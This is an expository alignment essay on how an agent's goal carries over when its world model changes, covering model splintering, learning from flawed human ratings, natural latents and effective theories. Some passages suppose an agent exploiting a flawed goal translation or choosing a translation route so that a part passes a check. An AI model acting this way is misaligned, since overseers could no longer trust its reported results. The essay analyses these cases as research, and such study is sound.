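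Suppose the designers of an agent meant to make diamond know about atoms but not nuclei, and the agent can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. The agent then sees evidence of nuclear and quantum physics. Its best explanation may be that a giant computer, made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. Its reasoning would be sound, but because its goal covers only indivisible carbon, it would care only about worlds where such carbon exists, and would try to make diamond in the world that contains the computer. Letting the agent consider any computer program that predicts its camera images would avoid this hypothesis, but then nobody would know where in a successful program to look for the diamond.

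Most people would want the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons, and to count those. *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky's essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, generalizes this: if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y should replace X in the utility function. The essay imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that nothing was ever really warm, or they could decide that the moving particles are the warmth they wanted all along and go on preferring warm summers. Yudkowsky recommends the second response but concedes that an agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent.

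The new concept is the one that best plays the old one's role, but that role may be unclear. If people had always valued the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chilli peppers as one thing, they would have to decide whether to keep valuing both. The goal may also contain a false theory. Someone might have come to believe that the good thing about warmth was caloric, a fluid that scientists once thought heat consisted of. It would be a mistake to look for the nearest thing to a fluid, perhaps electricity. The essay suggests going back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory and translating those instead.

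Some of these choices are about values, and no discovery in physics would settle them. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Whether diamond made from it counts toward the goal depends on why somebody wanted diamond.

Pärnpuu sorts the cases by difficulty. In the easiest, "bridge laws" connect each term of one theory with a term of the other. Pärnpuu's examples are heat and the chemical bond. Heat seems a fair example, but the silicon case suggests that bonds are harder. Next come cases in which many low-level states produce the same high-level one, as when two people are both in pain but their brain activity differs. This need not prevent an agent from rating outcomes, because a map like φ can send many states of the detailed model to one state of the coarse model. It does cause difficulty when the agent has to choose which detailed state to bring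 about. The hardest cases are those that the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called incommensurable. Newton's mechanics and Einstein's relativity both describe the motion of planets well, but on Feyerabend's account their concepts have no logical relation, and the theories share only their evidence.

### When features come apart

Changing models can make a goal ambiguous. In Newton's mechanics, the mass of an object is the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity, binding energy also affects mass, so a lead-208 nucleus has about 0.8 per cent less mass than its 208 nucleons would have separately. A goal that mentions the total mass of those nucleons could now refer to either the mass of the nucleus or the sum of their separate masses, which are the same in Newton's mechanics. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where an agent moves to a better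 model and features that always went together in the old one no longer do.

Armstrong starts from a refinement, a new model that covers every situation the old one covered and improves on it in some way. A rule *q* converts the new description *e* of a familiar situation into its old description. If *R* is the old reward function, a new reward function *R** is an acceptable translation if *R**(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*)) in familiar situations. This is de Blanc's formula with a deterministic map, except that it leaves the value of unfamiliar situations open. The goal has splintered if several natural translations give those situations different values.

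Suppose a robot's goal is to count red objects in a factory that handles red, smooth cubes and blue, furry eggs. The robot's model later expands to include texture and shape. It could now count red things, smooth things or cubes, or take any weighted average of the three counts, and get the same total. But if a red, furry cube arrives, counting by colour includes it and counting by texture does not. Extra detail does not cause this disagreement by itself. If the robot learned to tell red from reddish purple, and every cube was one or the other, all the sensible translations would still agree.

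Armstrong proposes that the agent treat splintering as a sign that its goal does not cover the situation. It could ask people questions at exactly those points, which would use their time efficiently. Or it could become more cautious the more the translations disagree, for instance by giving each outcome the lowest value that any of them gives it. Armstrong also proposes rewarding the agent for preserving background features that never varied in training. For example, an AI that learned to tell happy people from sad ones saw human beings in both groups, so its reward may not penalize replacing them with cheerful robots. The designers would list the background features that may change, because otherwise the agent would resist almost any change, including the passage of time.

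The translation has to be "natural" because otherwise one could always invent one that counted every red object except the newest, and every refinement of a model would split every goal into several. Nobody has a precise definition of "natural" that excludes only the contrived translations. A goal can also fail when the model stays the same. A program that learned to recognise cats from pictures of black cats and white dogs will probably misjudge a white cat, even though it uses the same features as before.

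In a ranking by Armstrong that Pärnpuu reproduces, the most dangerous result of an ontological crisis is a goal that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people may not notice that it has changed. Armstrong ranks a completely scrambled goal as less dangerous.

### Translating human judgements

So far the goal has been an explicit function of states. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' behaviour instead, so the goal is in the raters' ontology. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, worked out what a map between AI and human features must preserve for an AI to learn the right goal from such ratings. Raters' mistakes complicate this. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré describe, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes believed it had grasped a ball when it was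 only in front of the ball.

In their theory, λ lists how strongly each human feature is really present in a piece of behaviour, ε lists how strongly the person believes each one to be present after observing something, and *R* lists how much the person values each. The behaviour is worth λ·*R*, but the person's rating is ε·*R*. The AI has its own features, with true strengths λ̂, and it represents the person's beliefs in those features as ε̂. The ratings can carry over if there is a linear map Ψ from the AI's features to the human's with

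Ψλ̂ = λ and Ψε̂ = ε.

Ψ must map true strengths to true strengths and believed strengths to believed strengths. Then one set of weights on the AI's features, Ψᵀ*R*, reproduces both the person's ratings and the real values, because λ̂·Ψᵀ*R* = Ψλ̂·*R* = λ·*R*. The same steps work for ε.

One of their examples shows why the beliefs matter. A person rates blocks of computer code by four features, including whether the code is valid and whether it has a security vulnerability. Let *v* be the value of validity and *w* the value of a vulnerability, presumably negative. One block is valid but vulnerable, and the person rates it *v* because they miss the vulnerability. An AI that assumes the person saw everything will read this rating as *v* + *w*. If it has already learned *v* from other blocks, it will conclude that *w* is zero and that vulnerabilities don't matter. An AI that knew what the person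 believed would learn nothing about *w* from this block. It would need another block where the person notices the vulnerability and gives a rating of *v* + *w*, and it could then subtract *v* to find *w*.

Lang and Forré call this second requirement completeness. In its simplest form, it means that the true features of every possible behaviour can be obtained by adding and subtracting the person's beliefs about various observations. People can be wrong about much of what they see, provided they sometimes notice each feature that matters and the AI knows which mistakes they make. When the map exists and the AI's model is complete, any weights that fit all the ratings also give the right value to every behaviour.

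The suggestions for using these theorems are more speculative than the theorems themselves. Lang and Forré would take the internal activations of a large AI model as λ̂. Ψ only has to exist, so nobody has to write it down. Sparse autoencoders, which use a linear map to extract interpretable features from a model's activations, offer some hope that it does exist. The beliefs are harder, because ε̂ has to share the person's blind spots. One idea is to prompt the AI to think like a typical human evaluator, and another is to use an earlier, less capable version of it. But a model that imitates someone's answers may not represent the world as that person does. The theorems also assume exact maps, and Lang and Forré leave an approximate theory for future work.

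### Objections to translation

Colthurst (2013) argued that *U*∘φ can be the wrong utility function even when φ is right. Suppose a robot lives on a line with positions 0 to 9, and position *x* is worth *x*. It then discovers that there are 100 positions, from 0 to 99, and φ maps each one to an old position by dropping the last digit. The translated utility makes positions 20 to 29 all worth 2, so a robot at 20 has no reason to walk to 29, although its goal was to get as far along as possible. A utility of *x*/10, which rises steadily, seems closer to the original idea.

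Colthurst would therefore give the robot "meta-preferences", a prior over utility functions that favours smooth, symmetrical and simple ones. The robot would pick the most favoured function whose average over each group of ten new positions equals the old value. (Strictly, *x*/10 averages 0.45 too high in every group, but subtracting a constant from all utilities changes no decision.)

A reader replied that de Blanc's φ is probabilistic, so its probabilities could shift gradually between old states and make the new utility rise gradually too. That answers the objection that *U*∘φ must change in steps. But φ smooths the utility according to how the states behave, and the owner may want something else. If the robot's goal was to cross a finish line, a sudden jump in utility would be correct, and a gradual rise would reward it for stopping short. An advantage of meta-preferences is that someone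 has to state them openly. Colthurst accepts that mathematics can supply only part of them and that the designer has to supply the rest.

Colthurst also thought that an agent should rarely need to construct φ, because evidence for a new theory usually comes with a map between it and the old one. Special relativity put a limit on velocities, but it also showed how to combine them. The argument is convincing when one theory replaces another, since the new one has to explain why the old one worked. It helps less with the liquid-drop and shell models of the nucleus, because neither replaced the other.

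Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, doubts that translation is the right problem to work on. If designers write both an agent's hypotheses and its goal in one ontology, the agent can never leave that ontology. It will either become confused or, like the diamond maximiser, explain everything in the old terms. Christiano considers such designs unlikely anyway. He argues that a system that learns its goal from people has to extend it to unfamiliar cases long before it discovers new physics, and if it does that well, it will probably cope with a new ontology too, without a separate method for translating its goal.

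But if every solution has to deal with changes of ontology, it is also reasonable to begin by studying those changes separately. Christiano's expectation also seems more likely to hold for gradual learning than for an agent with several models. An agent that switches from a continuum model to a quantum one in the middle of a plan has to apply its goal immediately to states that look nothing like the ones people rated. Still, Christiano's point is a good reason not to insist on an explicit map, and Lang and Forré's theory doesn't need one.

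A more serious worry is that an agent searching for the plan with the best translated score may find a terrible state that φ maps to an excellent old one. One such error could be enough, so a map that is right for 99.9 per cent of states could still be unsafe. De Blanc's criterion does not prevent this, because it gives prediction errors equal weight across all states and ignores how much harm each error could do.

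### Two models in use at once

All these methods translate a goal from one model to another. In the silicon example, the agent keeps several models in use instead of replacing an old one, so it needs maps in both directions. De Blanc's two maps are not inverses of each other, so translating a goal into another model and back can change it.

If the agent translates the middle cell of the five-cell corridor into the four-cell model and back, it gets the middle cell again with a probability of only 0.276, cell 2 with 0.360 and cell 4 with 0.355. De Blanc's description of the round trip as close to leaving everything unchanged is therefore wrong for the middle cell, though it is true of the ends and roughly true of cells 2 and 3 in the four-cell model, which return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85.

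Suppose the goal in the five-cell model is to be in the middle cell, or (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Translating this into the four-cell model gives (0, 0.270, 0.283, 0), and translating it back gives (0, 0.270, 0.276, 0.283, 0). Cell 4 now has a slightly higher value than the middle cell, only because of the details of the search.

Errors also build up if the agent retranslates its current goal at each switch. The goal of being in the second of four cells becomes (0, 0.851, 0.142, 0) after one round trip between models. After ten round trips with the same matrices, the second cell is worth about 0.47 and the third about 0.45, so the agent has almost no preference between them.

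The agent can stop this drift by keeping the original goal and translating it afresh each time. Armstrong's work gives another reason to do this. Suppose every red object in the training examples was a cube and every cube was red. The agent first enters a wider world with a model that includes only colour, so it naturally extends its goal to counting red objects. When it later adds shape to the model, counting red objects still makes sense, so nothing seems wrong. If it had compared the full model directly with the training examples, it would have noticed that the goal might have been about cubes.

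Keeping the original ties the goal permanently to one model, so the goal can never depend on anything that model leaves out. A goal written for the four-cell corridor, for example, cannot single out the middle of five cells. Some goals also need more than one model. The owner of a silicon part may want it to last ten years without cracking and to contain fewer than a certain number of boron atoms. The continuum model suits the first requirement but has no atoms to count, while the atomic model is too slow to simulate ten years.

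With three models, the result can also depend on the route. Suppose the models record the length of a flaw to the nearest hundredth of a millimetre, tenth of a millimetre and whole millimetre, and the owner rejects any part with a flaw of 3 millimetres or more in the whole-millimetre model. A flaw of 2.45 millimetres rounds directly to 2, so the part passes. If the length is translated through the middle model, it becomes 2.5 and then 3, so the part fails, even though each step uses the most accurate map available. An agent that could choose the route could therefore decide whether the part passes, and so would fail the test of no gain from switching.

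If the maps were exact, two routes would both satisfy Lang and Forré's condition Ψλ̂ = λ, so they would give the same human features, λ, for every behaviour. When two routes disagree about an outcome, at least one of the maps must therefore be inexact, but the disagreement does not show which.

Inexact maps are sometimes harmless. The goal of standing at the right end of the corridor stays practically unchanged however many times it is translated back and forth, because both models give that cell a sensor reading that no other cell has. The maps only need to preserve the distinctions on which the goal depends. Researchers study natural latents, a kind of latent variable, to learn which concepts different models can be relied on to share.

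## Which concepts are guaranteed to carry over between models?

A latent variable is a quantity that a model posits to explain observations, such as the bias of a coin or the temperature of a gas. Two models can make identical predictions and still posit different latent variables, so a goal stated in one model's latents may refer to nothing in the other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved in *Natural Latents* which latents avoid this problem. Wentworth had earlier proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, a broader and more contested claim that many kinds of minds will arrive at the same concepts because of how the world works. The theorem is much better established than the hypothesis, and it may be enough for stating a goal.

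### The theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. (One agent could also use both models.) Both models cover two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as readings from instruments in different places. Alice's model explains these observations with a latent variable *A*, and Bob's explains them with a latent variable *B*.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models give the same probability to every combination of observations. They also assume that each latent fully explains why the observations are related, a condition called mediation. Bob's latent satisfies it if

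*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *B*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *B*) *P*(*X*₂ | *B*),

which means that once Bob knows *B*, *X*₁ tells him nothing more about *X*₂. If he rolls a die of unknown bias many times, the early rolls help him predict the later ones, but only because they reveal the bias. Once he knows the bias, they no longer help.

A latent satisfies redundancy if each observation determines it without the other. For Alice's latent, this means

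*A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a picture of a bike, in which any small patch of the bike is enough to tell its colour. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, *A* = *g*(*B*), whichever mediating latent Bob uses. The theorem is that she can be sure of this if and only if *A* is a natural latent.

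A natural latent is enough because each value of *B* allows only one value of *A*. Given a value of *B*, mediation makes *X*₁ and *X*₂ independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But redundancy makes them always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, because otherwise they would sometimes differ by chance. So *A* cannot vary once *B* is fixed. Informally, anything the two observations have in common must go through Bob's latent, including Alice's latent.

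The other direction holds because Bob can choose any latent that satisfies mediation. He could use the first observation as his latent, *B* = *X*₁. This satisfies mediation because once he knows *X*₁, *X*₂ provides no further information about it. For Alice's guarantee to cover this choice, *A* must be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also choose *B* = *X*₂, so *A* must be a function of *X*₂ too. Those two requirements together are redundancy. Alice's latent satisfied mediation by assumption, so it must be natural.

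If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observations, each latent determines the other, so they differ only in their labels. However, the theorem does not provide *g*, so Alice and Bob would still have to work out which of their words refer to which latents.

### What this means for a goal

The proof that a natural latent is guaranteed to carry over doesn't use the fact that Alice's latent mediates. This is convenient because a goal usually concerns one feature of an outcome and doesn't have to explain the rest. If each of two observations would reveal whether the goal is met, any latent that explains how those observations are related must also contain that information.

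Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the detailed states of the left and right halves of the silicon part that somebody wants to keep from cracking. If the part splits down the middle, each half has a fresh face, so either half alone reveals the split. "Split" is therefore redundant. It does not mediate, because even once we know the part has split, the bumps on one face predict the hollows in the other. A latent that does mediate would have to record the whole path of the crack, and that path implies that the part has split. So "split" carries over to any model that can explain why the two faces match.

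One missing atom deep in the left half leaves practically no trace in the right half. These two observations therefore don't guarantee that a goal forbidding missing atoms will carry over between models, and the continuum model does not represent missing atoms.

Some precise goals also fail to carry over between models. Suppose someone flips a coin 2,000 times in two batches and wants the total number of heads to be odd. Neither batch alone gives any indication of whether it is, and the answer can't be recovered from a model whose only latent is the coin's bias.

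### Two thousand coin flips

Exact natural latents are rare. Real observations usually determine a latent only approximately, and they are only approximately independent given it. The theorem has a version for this, which measures errors in bits. The conditional entropy *H*(*A* | *B*) is the uncertainty about *A* that remains, on average, for someone who knows *B*. It is zero if *B* determines *A*, and one bit if *A* is still as uncertain as the toss of a fair coin. If ε₁ is the error in mediation and ε₂ is the larger of the two errors in redundancy, then

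*H*(*A* | *B*) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias *B* and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, *A*, which only shows whether heads or tails was more common. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε₁ is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch nearly always has the same median, and on average it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. So ε₂ is 0.058, and the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Adding the two redundancy errors separately tightens the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, so the 0.12-bit bound is nearly three times too large.

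These averages don't show that the uncertainty is concentrated in nearly fair coins. Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from a batch of 1,000 flips, so she is in real doubt only about coins within 0.03 of fair. These coins make up 6 per cent of the possibilities, and for those closest to fair, the median is uncertain by about one bit. This is harmless if Carol gets a coin at random. But an agent that searched for coins with some other property might end up with nearly fair ones every time, and the average would then understate her uncertainty.

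The median is redundant but is not a natural latent. Someone who knows the median of the first batch can still learn a lot about the second (about three bits) from the first batch's other details. The bias does better, but no finite number of flips can determine it exactly, so one would have to round it. Coarser rounding makes the batches more likely to give the same value but leaves more of their relationship unexplained.

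The result also depends on how one groups the flips into observations. A single flip gives very little information about the bias, so redundancy would fail badly if each observation were one flip. It nearly holds when each observation is a large batch.

### Temperature

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, the observations could be the exact states of several small regions. Each region should give about the same temperature, provided it isn't too small. In a simple gas at 300 kelvin, a temperature estimated from the energy of 100 atoms is typically off by 24 kelvin. With a million atoms, the error is about a quarter of a kelvin. At normal pressure, a million atoms fit into a cube less than half a micrometre across, so redundancy is easy to achieve.

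Mediation holds approximately because the motion of the atoms is chaotic. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* explains this with a box of billiard balls whose positions are numbers with infinitely many digits. As the balls collide, later and later digits affect the large-scale behaviour of the system, so someone who knew only the first ten digits soon couldn't predict where the balls were. Only quantities that collisions leave unchanged, such as the total energy, remain predictable. *Natural Latents*, an essay with the same main title as Wentworth and Lorell's paper, therefore treats average energy as a natural latent between states of the gas at different times. Regions of the gas that are far enough apart are likewise almost independent given the temperature.

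Any latent variable that explains why distant parts of the gas are equally warm determines the temperature, so an agent whose goal is to keep the gas below 350 kelvin can switch to a model made up only of atoms without losing that goal. For the same reason, Yudkowsky's warmth-loving species could find something in the new physics that its value applied to.

The example depends on equilibrium. If a heater sits at one end of the container, the regions have different temperatures, and no single number is redundant across them all. The example also depends on what the agent is unsure about. If the agent doesn't know how much gas is in the container, distant regions also share information about density, and the natural latent becomes a pair of numbers.

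### Condensation

A single natural latent covers only what all the observations share. Most descriptions of the world also have concepts that apply to only some observations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with systems of such concepts.

In a small example from *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a fair coin decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for each word.

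A description of the data stores concepts, each labeled with its scope, the set of words it is about. The concepts that apply to a word must be enough to reconstruct it. Answering a question about a group of words requires reading every concept whose scope overlaps the group, and the score is the number of bits read. The best possible score is the amount of information in those words.

| | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three words |
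|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible score | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic stored once, for all three words | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each word stored separately | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic stored for words 2 and 3 only | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Storing each word separately requires reading the topic several times, because every word contains it. Giving the topic the wrong scope makes some questions take too much work to answer and leaves others unaffected. Only the arrangement in which all three words share the topic gets the best score every time.

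Eisenstat proved that any two systems of concepts that reach the best score for every question must largely agree. For any group of words, the concepts in one system whose scope includes the whole group jointly determine the corresponding concepts in the other, and vice versa. Individual concepts need not match one to one, since the two systems may divide the same information differently between a group and the larger groups that contain it.

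Wentworth and Lorell allow Bob any latent that mediates, including one full of irrelevant detail, whereas Eisenstat's result requires Bob's whole system to be as efficient as Alice's. But Eisenstat's result covers all the concepts in both systems, including those that concern a single observation. In Kirchner's example, condensation covers both the topic and the choice between "cat" and "dog" for the second word. The topic is also a natural latent, because any one word reveals it and the words are independent given it. The choice between "cat" and "dog" is not a natural latent, because no other word carries any information about it.

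Real data rarely allow a perfect score. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a looser condition called almost perfect condensation. Instead of requiring any single observation a latent affects to reveal it, given the broader latents, this condition requires only that a large enough number of those observations do so. If the scopes of different latents are also far enough apart, the latents of two such systems should match one to one. Otherwise, a small set of latents in one system determines each latent in the other.

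For example, suppose a walker takes random steps left and right. Two agents summarise the walk by noting the walker's position at a few moments, then at some moments in between, and so on, but they choose different moments. No note in one summary corresponds exactly to a note in the other, but a few notes from one are enough to be fairly confident of any note in the other at a similar level of detail. A goal about one note would become a goal about several, which is inconvenient but manageable. Eisenstat would like to know what the theory implies about two different renormalisation schemes (procedures physicists use to average out fine detail), but this is still open.

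There is little evidence yet about how well the theory works in practice. Kirchner did not test its central claim, that two good systems of concepts agree, but did apply the score to concepts extracted from small language models. The score ranked extraction methods sensibly on data with a known structure. On random stretches of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing every word separately. Kirchner does not conclude from this that ordinary text lacks shared concepts, because the observations in this test were positions in the stretch, such as "the third word". There is no reason for the third word of a random stretch to have a fixed relationship with the seventh.

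Both theories therefore need someone to divide the world into suitable observations. A reader of the essay *Natural Latents* objected that this is circular. Dogs may cluster neatly when one compares their fur and genomes, but choosing those features requires already knowing something about dogs. The objection is less serious for scientific models, where instruments usually supply the observations. Two thermometers in different places are a reasonable choice even for someone with no theory of heat.

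### When the models predict different things

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observations. The approximate version relaxes the mediation and redundancy conditions but keeps this assumption. Condensation also starts from a single set of probabilities for both systems. Yet conflicting scientific models often make different predictions.

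*X*₁ and *X*₂ do not have to include everything that the two models predict. When chemists learned that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, they changed their expectations about what an electric current would do to it, but not about its boiling point. The theorem could apply to boiling but not to electric currents. As stated, then, the guarantee covers at most the observations on which the models agree.

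However, the proof takes place entirely within Bob's model and requires only that *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) always match under Bob's probabilities. How likely each value is doesn't matter. The quantum and empirical simulations of silicon predict different times for a part to split, but if a split part has a fresh face on each half in both, "split" means the same thing in both.

The argument also works for small mismatches. Suppose Bob's latent mediates exactly, but his model allows a 1 per cent chance that the two observations give different answers to a yes-or-no question. His latent then determines Alice's answer, as read from *X*₁, to within 0.08 bits. If the chance is 50 per cent, the bound is one bit, which guarantees nothing about a yes-or-no answer.

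Conflicts between models are serious when one model links two observations and the other does not. In the shell model, a filled neutron shell affects both how easily the next neutron comes off and the angular momentum of a nucleus one neutron short, so "filled shell" looks like a good redundant concept. The liquid-drop model does not link these two observations, so a goal about filled shells is not guaranteed to carry over.

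Armstrong's "model splintering" is the same kind of failure. Defining the factory robot's goal by colour, texture or shape gave the same result until its model allowed for red, furry cubes. The theorem doesn't determine which feature the goal should follow, but it does show that the risk arises when a new model allows two ways of reading the verdict to differ after they have always matched.

Scientific models also need some preparation before any of this applies to them. Given a part and a load, continuum mechanics gives a single answer, not a probability. Someone has to add probabilities for the flaws in the part, the loads it will meet and the errors of the instruments, and two models may differ only because different people chose these probabilities. Coarser observations often help, such as lengths recorded to the nearest millimetre. Models whose predictions differ in the tenth decimal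 place may still match to the nearest millimetre, and a latent that explains the fine readings also explains the coarse ones. However, coarse observations reveal less, so fewer goals are redundant across them.

### Will different minds find the same concepts?

The theorem applies to natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell note do not always exist. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a stronger claim. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an earlier critique, describes it as the view that there are compact summaries of the information relevant to prediction, and that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them. If that is true, an agent's models would probably share most of the concepts that people care about, and nobody would need to check them one by one.

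Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect some convergence. A natural latent is the smallest latent that mediates between the observations, so a system with limited capacity has an incentive to use it. It also contains all the information that can be recovered from every observation on its own, so it suits a system that must still work after losing any one input. These reasons are plausible, but they are not part of the theorem.

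Margot Stakenborg (2026), in *An ontology of representations*, accepts the mathematics but rejects the inference from it to the hypothesis. Stakenborg argues that even the gas, the best example, involves choices that the physics does not determine. To calculate the entropy of a gas, physicists count the detailed states that would look the same on a large scale. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many such states, and physicists have to divide the possibilities into cells and count those instead, which is called coarse-graining. The entropy depends on the size of the cells. If it is calculated from the exact probabilities, without cells, it never increases, so its familiar increase depends partly on the chosen level of description. Stakenborg adds that temperature has no single microscopic basis, because a gas of atoms and a gas of particles of light both have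 temperatures but consist of very different things.

These points are correct, but they are weaker objections to temperature than to entropy. Temperature depends on how fast entropy rises with energy. Making all the cells smaller adds the same constant to the entropy at every energy, so the temperature doesn't change. The theorem also doesn't require temperature to have the same microscopic basis everywhere. If atoms and light have reached equilibrium in the same box, measuring either one gives the temperature of both, as redundancy requires.

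Choices about scale are harder to dismiss. Stakenborg quotes Wentworth's view that the few numbers that summarise a gas are a property of the gas itself, and would be the same for a human, a superintelligence or an alien. But Wentworth adds that a relatively short time has to pass first. In a hundredth of a nanosecond, most air molecules do not collide, and their exact velocities predict their later positions much better than the temperature does. An observer working at that scale would have good reason to use other concepts.

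One could reply that the choice of scale is not a matter of taste, since anyone predicting the state of the gas an hour from now will need the same few numbers. Even someone who only cared about where one molecule would end up could learn hardly anything from its present state beyond what those numbers provide. This seems right, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Stakenborg does not deny that the environment pushes learners towards certain concepts, only that the push is the same at every scale.

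For an agent with several scientific models, though, the difficulty is that the models work at different scales. A week of quantum calculation covers about six picoseconds. If a breaking bond heats the tip of a crack in silicon, the heat can spread at most about 50 nanometres in that time, which is as far as sound travels. The tip and the rest of the part therefore have different temperatures throughout the simulation, so "the temperature of the part" is a natural latent for the continuum model over an hour but not for the quantum model over six picoseconds. Stakenborg also argues that the mathematical limits connecting theories at different scales are often abrupt, which would make it even harder to carry concepts across.

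One reader replied to Stakenborg with results from training a neural network on which things occur close together in time. The network reached 97 per cent accuracy in training when the body of text was small enough to memorise, but nothing it learned transferred to new material. Its accuracy fell to about 43 per cent when there was too much text to memorise, but it could then sort novels it had never seen into coherent groups. Shuffling the order of events removed most of the signal, and the same kind of signal also revealed structure in data on gene activity. The reader concluded that "both camps are partly wrong", because convergence is not automatic but the order of events in the world constrains learning more than Stakenborg allows. The results fit the first claim well, but the gene data are weaker support for the second, since they show that one way of learning works in two fields, not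 that two models have learned the same concepts.

Stakenborg expects AI systems trained on human text and pictures to keep using concepts that people recognise. But this would depend on how developers train them, which could change. A model trained only on quantum simulations might develop concepts that do not correspond to everyday objects. Science agents increasingly rely on specialised models, so it would be unwise to assume that a goal carries over to all of them.

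For a particular goal, one can check whether the concept carries over rather than assume it does. The owner of the silicon part needs at least two separate observations that would each reveal a crack, which could be an ultrasound scan and a stiffness measurement, and needs to know whether every model the agent uses predicts that they will agree. If one model allows a crack that shows up in the scan but leaves the stiffness unchanged, the owner should decide which of the two matters before the agent starts choosing designs.

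## Can a goal stated at one scale ignore the physics at other scales?

A goal can often ignore finer physics, but only down to some size and only to some accuracy. Physicists can work out both limits using effective theories, which describe one range of scales and sum up finer detail in a few measured numbers. The continuum model of silicon, for example, represents atoms only through constants such as the stiffness and the surface energy γ. Manohar (2018) points out in *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* that engineers design bridges with Newton's laws and the measured stiffness of steel, without needing the mass of the Higgs boson. In an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, Batterman calls such continuum equations "remarkably safe". In the nineteenth century, some physicists tried to derive these equations from assumptions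 about atoms, but those who ignored the unknown details did better.

### Fermi's theory of the weak force

The weak force causes some particles to decay. For example, a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, turns into an electron and two neutrinos. Physicists now explain this with the W boson, a particle that the muon emits and that almost immediately turns into the electron and one of the neutrinos. The W boson's mass corresponds to an energy of about 80 GeV, compared with just under 1 GeV for a proton. Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory has no W boson, but it still works well at low energies.

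To build such a theory today, physicists first choose a scale, here energies well below 80 GeV. They keep the particles that can appear at that scale (the muon, electron and neutrinos), drop the W, and absorb its effects into a measured constant. In Fermi's theory the four particles interact at a single point, and the constant is the strength of that interaction, *G*, which physicists get from the muon's lifetime. Manohar notes that the theory then predicts the electron's energy distribution with no further input.

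The last step is to estimate the error. In the full theory, exchanging a W boson at energy *E* contributes the factor

1/(*M*² − *E*²) = (1/*M*²)(1 + *E*²/*M*² + *E*⁴/*M*⁴ + …),

where *M* is 80 GeV. Fermi's theory keeps only the first term, so it misses a fraction (*E*/*M*)² of the total. As *Effective Field Theories* (1995) observes, at this level the method is just a fancy way of approximating the factor for the W. One can make the error smaller by keeping another term:

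| Energy | Error of Fermi's theory | Error with the next term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GeV | 0.016% | 0.000002% |
| 10 GeV | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 40 GeV | 25% | 6% |

At 80 GeV the series no longer converges, and adding terms doesn't help.

Not every coarse model has this structure. Manohar's example is a simple quark model that gives the properties of particles such as the proton to within about 25 per cent. It is as accurate as Fermi's theory at 40 GeV, but it isn't the first term of a series, so there is no next term to add. An agent could state an error for either model, but only Fermi's theory provides a procedure for reducing that error.

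Physicists used Fermi's theory for decades before they knew the mass of the W, so they could not have calculated the table. They could estimate an upper limit on the theory's range from its constant *G*, which is 1.166 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV². *GE*² is therefore a pure number, and the theory must fail by the time *GE*² approaches one, at around 300 GeV. But at 40 GeV, *GE*² is only 0.019, so someone who used it to estimate the error would have expected about 2 per cent, when the actual error is 25 per cent. *G* alone can't give the W's mass, because it also depends on how strongly the W interacts. Precise measurements at lower energies can give a better estimate of the mass, because a discrepancy of 1.6 per cent at 10 GeV would point to a particle of about 80 GeV.

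### Renormalisation and decoupling

Leaving out the W is less simple than it looks in the table, because in quantum theory fluctuations at every energy contribute to even a low-energy process. Adding them naively gives infinity. Physicists impose a cutoff, an energy above which they leave the fluctuations out, and adjust the constants of the theory until its predictions agree with a few measurements. This adjustment is called renormalisation. If they move the cutoff, they readjust the constants and the low-energy predictions stay the same.

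A chain of equal weights joined by springs behaves similarly. If the weights have mass *m* and spacing *a*, and the springs have stiffness *k*, long waves travel along the chain at a speed of *a*√(*k*/*m*). Merging the weights in pairs gives new weights with mass 2*m* and spacing 2*a*. The springs between them have stiffness *k*/2, because two springs in a row stretch twice as far under the same force. Long waves now travel at 2*a*√((*k*/2)/(2*m*)), the same speed as before. The merged chain can no longer carry the shortest waves, but its new constants preserve the speed of the long ones.

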